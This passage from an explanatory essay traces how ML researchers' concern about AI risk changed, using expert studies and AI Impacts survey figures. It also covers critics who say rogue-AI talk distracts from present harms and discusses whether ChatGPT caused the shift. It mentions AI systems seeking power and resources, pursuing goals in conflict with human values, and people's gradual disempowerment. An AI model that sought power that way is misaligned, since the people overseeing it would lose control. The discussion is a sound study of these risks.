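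"Power-seeking" names something an AI system does, while "loss of control" names something that happens to people, and it could happen in several ways. In the Los Angeles Times article *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026), David Krueger, who runs a non-profit concerned with large-scale AI risks and co-authored the ICML paper on gradual disempowerment, says one way is that as AI automates more of the economy, "we are handing over more and more power to it". This could happen even if no system seeks power. The older idea of power-seeking persists, as when the researcher who resigned from Anthropic warned of systems that would "acquire real power and resources". But "loss of control" covers both worries, so people who disagree about whether AI will seek power can all use the term.

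*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a large expert study, uses a third phrase, AI "pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values", for one of its risk categories. All 272 participants had experience working on AI risk, and 46% counted this among their areas of expertise. They judged 24 categories of risk over three rounds and saw one another's reasoning between rounds. When they chose their top three concerns, weapons and cyberattacks came first with 26.8%, followed by power centralisation with 23.5%, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*. Power centralisation here means that a few people or organisations gain power through AI, not that an AI gains it. So a system with its own goals was not these specialists' leading concern for the years to 2030, though their answers might well differ over a longer period.

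### Did rogue AI distract from present harms?

Critics of the 2023 statement, and of an open letter that March calling for a pause in AI development, objected to the whole subject. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and others argued that talk of future superhuman AI draws attention away from harm that companies are already doing through biased software, exploited workers and surveillance. On this view, warnings about rogue AI also help the companies by making their products sound powerful and by shifting responsibility from the people who built the machines to the machines themselves.

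When Field asked ML researchers about the top misconception concerning catastrophic risk, one wrote that the most pressing danger was "evil corporations using AI in unethical ways". Another thought the misconception was that catastrophe would come from rogue AI, when it could come from harms that build up slowly, such as false news, inequality and autonomous weapons.

Hendrycks replied in 2023 that societies can manage several risks at once, and that ignoring present harms would be as reckless as focusing only on them. He had taken the same position in his agenda for ML researchers.

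The surveys don't show talk of rogue AI crowding out other concerns among ML researchers. In the December 2024 round, according to Portfolio, 83% thought that AI making false information easier to spread deserved substantial or extreme concern, between 69% and 72% thought the same of worsening inequality and of authoritarian control, and 46% thought so of powerful AI with the wrong goals. In the 2023 round, Grace and colleagues gave half the respondents an extra example of safety research, about bias in AI. The example didn't change how many wanted more safety research, so researchers didn't seem to see bias and safety as rival subjects.

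The critics had more than researchers in mind, though. Surveys of researchers can't show whether newspapers and legislators spent less time on biased hiring software because they were discussing extinction. A society can attend to many risks, but conferences have limited slots and funders have limited budgets. It's unclear whether the NSF programme took money from other work. Its private partner had earmarked $5 million for risks from advanced AI and probably wouldn't have spent it on fairness instead, but the rest of the programme's money might have gone elsewhere.

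The two groups also publish largely in different places. *Whose Safety?* (2026), which asks whether AI safety research deals with anti-Blackness, draws on 69,290 papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025. Only 2.5% are from conferences on ethics and society, which the paper calls the primary home of research on fairness and accountability. An ML researcher could easily read a great deal about "safety" without coming across that research.

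### Was it ChatGPT?

Any change in researchers' opinions has an obvious rival explanation. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and within months the technology itself may have done more to make people think about advanced AI than any paper could. The AI Impacts surveys help here because one of them finished shortly before the release:

| Survey | Wanted society to give AI safety research higher priority | Timing |
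|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 49% | The year of "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" |
| Summer 2022 | 68% | After the 2021 agenda, before ChatGPT |
| October 2023 | 70% | After ChatGPT, the extinction statement and the 2023 overview |
| December 2024 | 72% | After two years of ChatGPT and its successors |

Most of the increase came before ChatGPT was released, so ChatGPT can't have caused it. The agendas probably didn't cause much of it either. The first of them appeared less than a year before the 2022 survey, and in a separate 2019 survey a strong majority of 524 researchers already wanted safety research prioritised more. Hendrycks and his co-authors were writing for a community that already largely favoured safety research in principle, and the harder task was getting its members to do some.

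ChatGPT seems to have changed researchers' views on timing much more than their views on danger. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, their combined forecast for when machines would have a 50% chance of outperforming people at every task moved from 2060 to 2047. Over the same period, which included the release of ChatGPT, the statement on extinction and the overview of catastrophic risks, the average probability they gave to an extremely bad long-run outcome, such as extinction, fell from 14% to 9%. Grace and colleagues surveyed more conferences the second time, but respondents from the original two had much the same views as the rest.

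The estimates of extinction risk had risen again by the end of 2024, though only slightly. More capable models are one plausible reason, but nobody asked respondents why they had changed their minds.

Events have since become a stronger rival explanation for concern among ML researchers. According to a September 2026 Bloomberg article relayed by Insider.gr (2026), people who predict catastrophe had seemed to be losing the argument for most of the previous two years. Then OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, and other developers reported similar incidents. Any rise in researchers' concern after July 2026 will be very hard to attribute to documents written several years earlier.

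The first poll since then is small, and its results are mixed. The news site Cybernews surveyed 103 AI researchers online in early October 2026. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 30% found it very plausible, and another 33% somewhat plausible, that a self-improving system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years. But most respondents saw the main dangers in how people might use AI and in its effects on society, rather than in uncontrollable AI.
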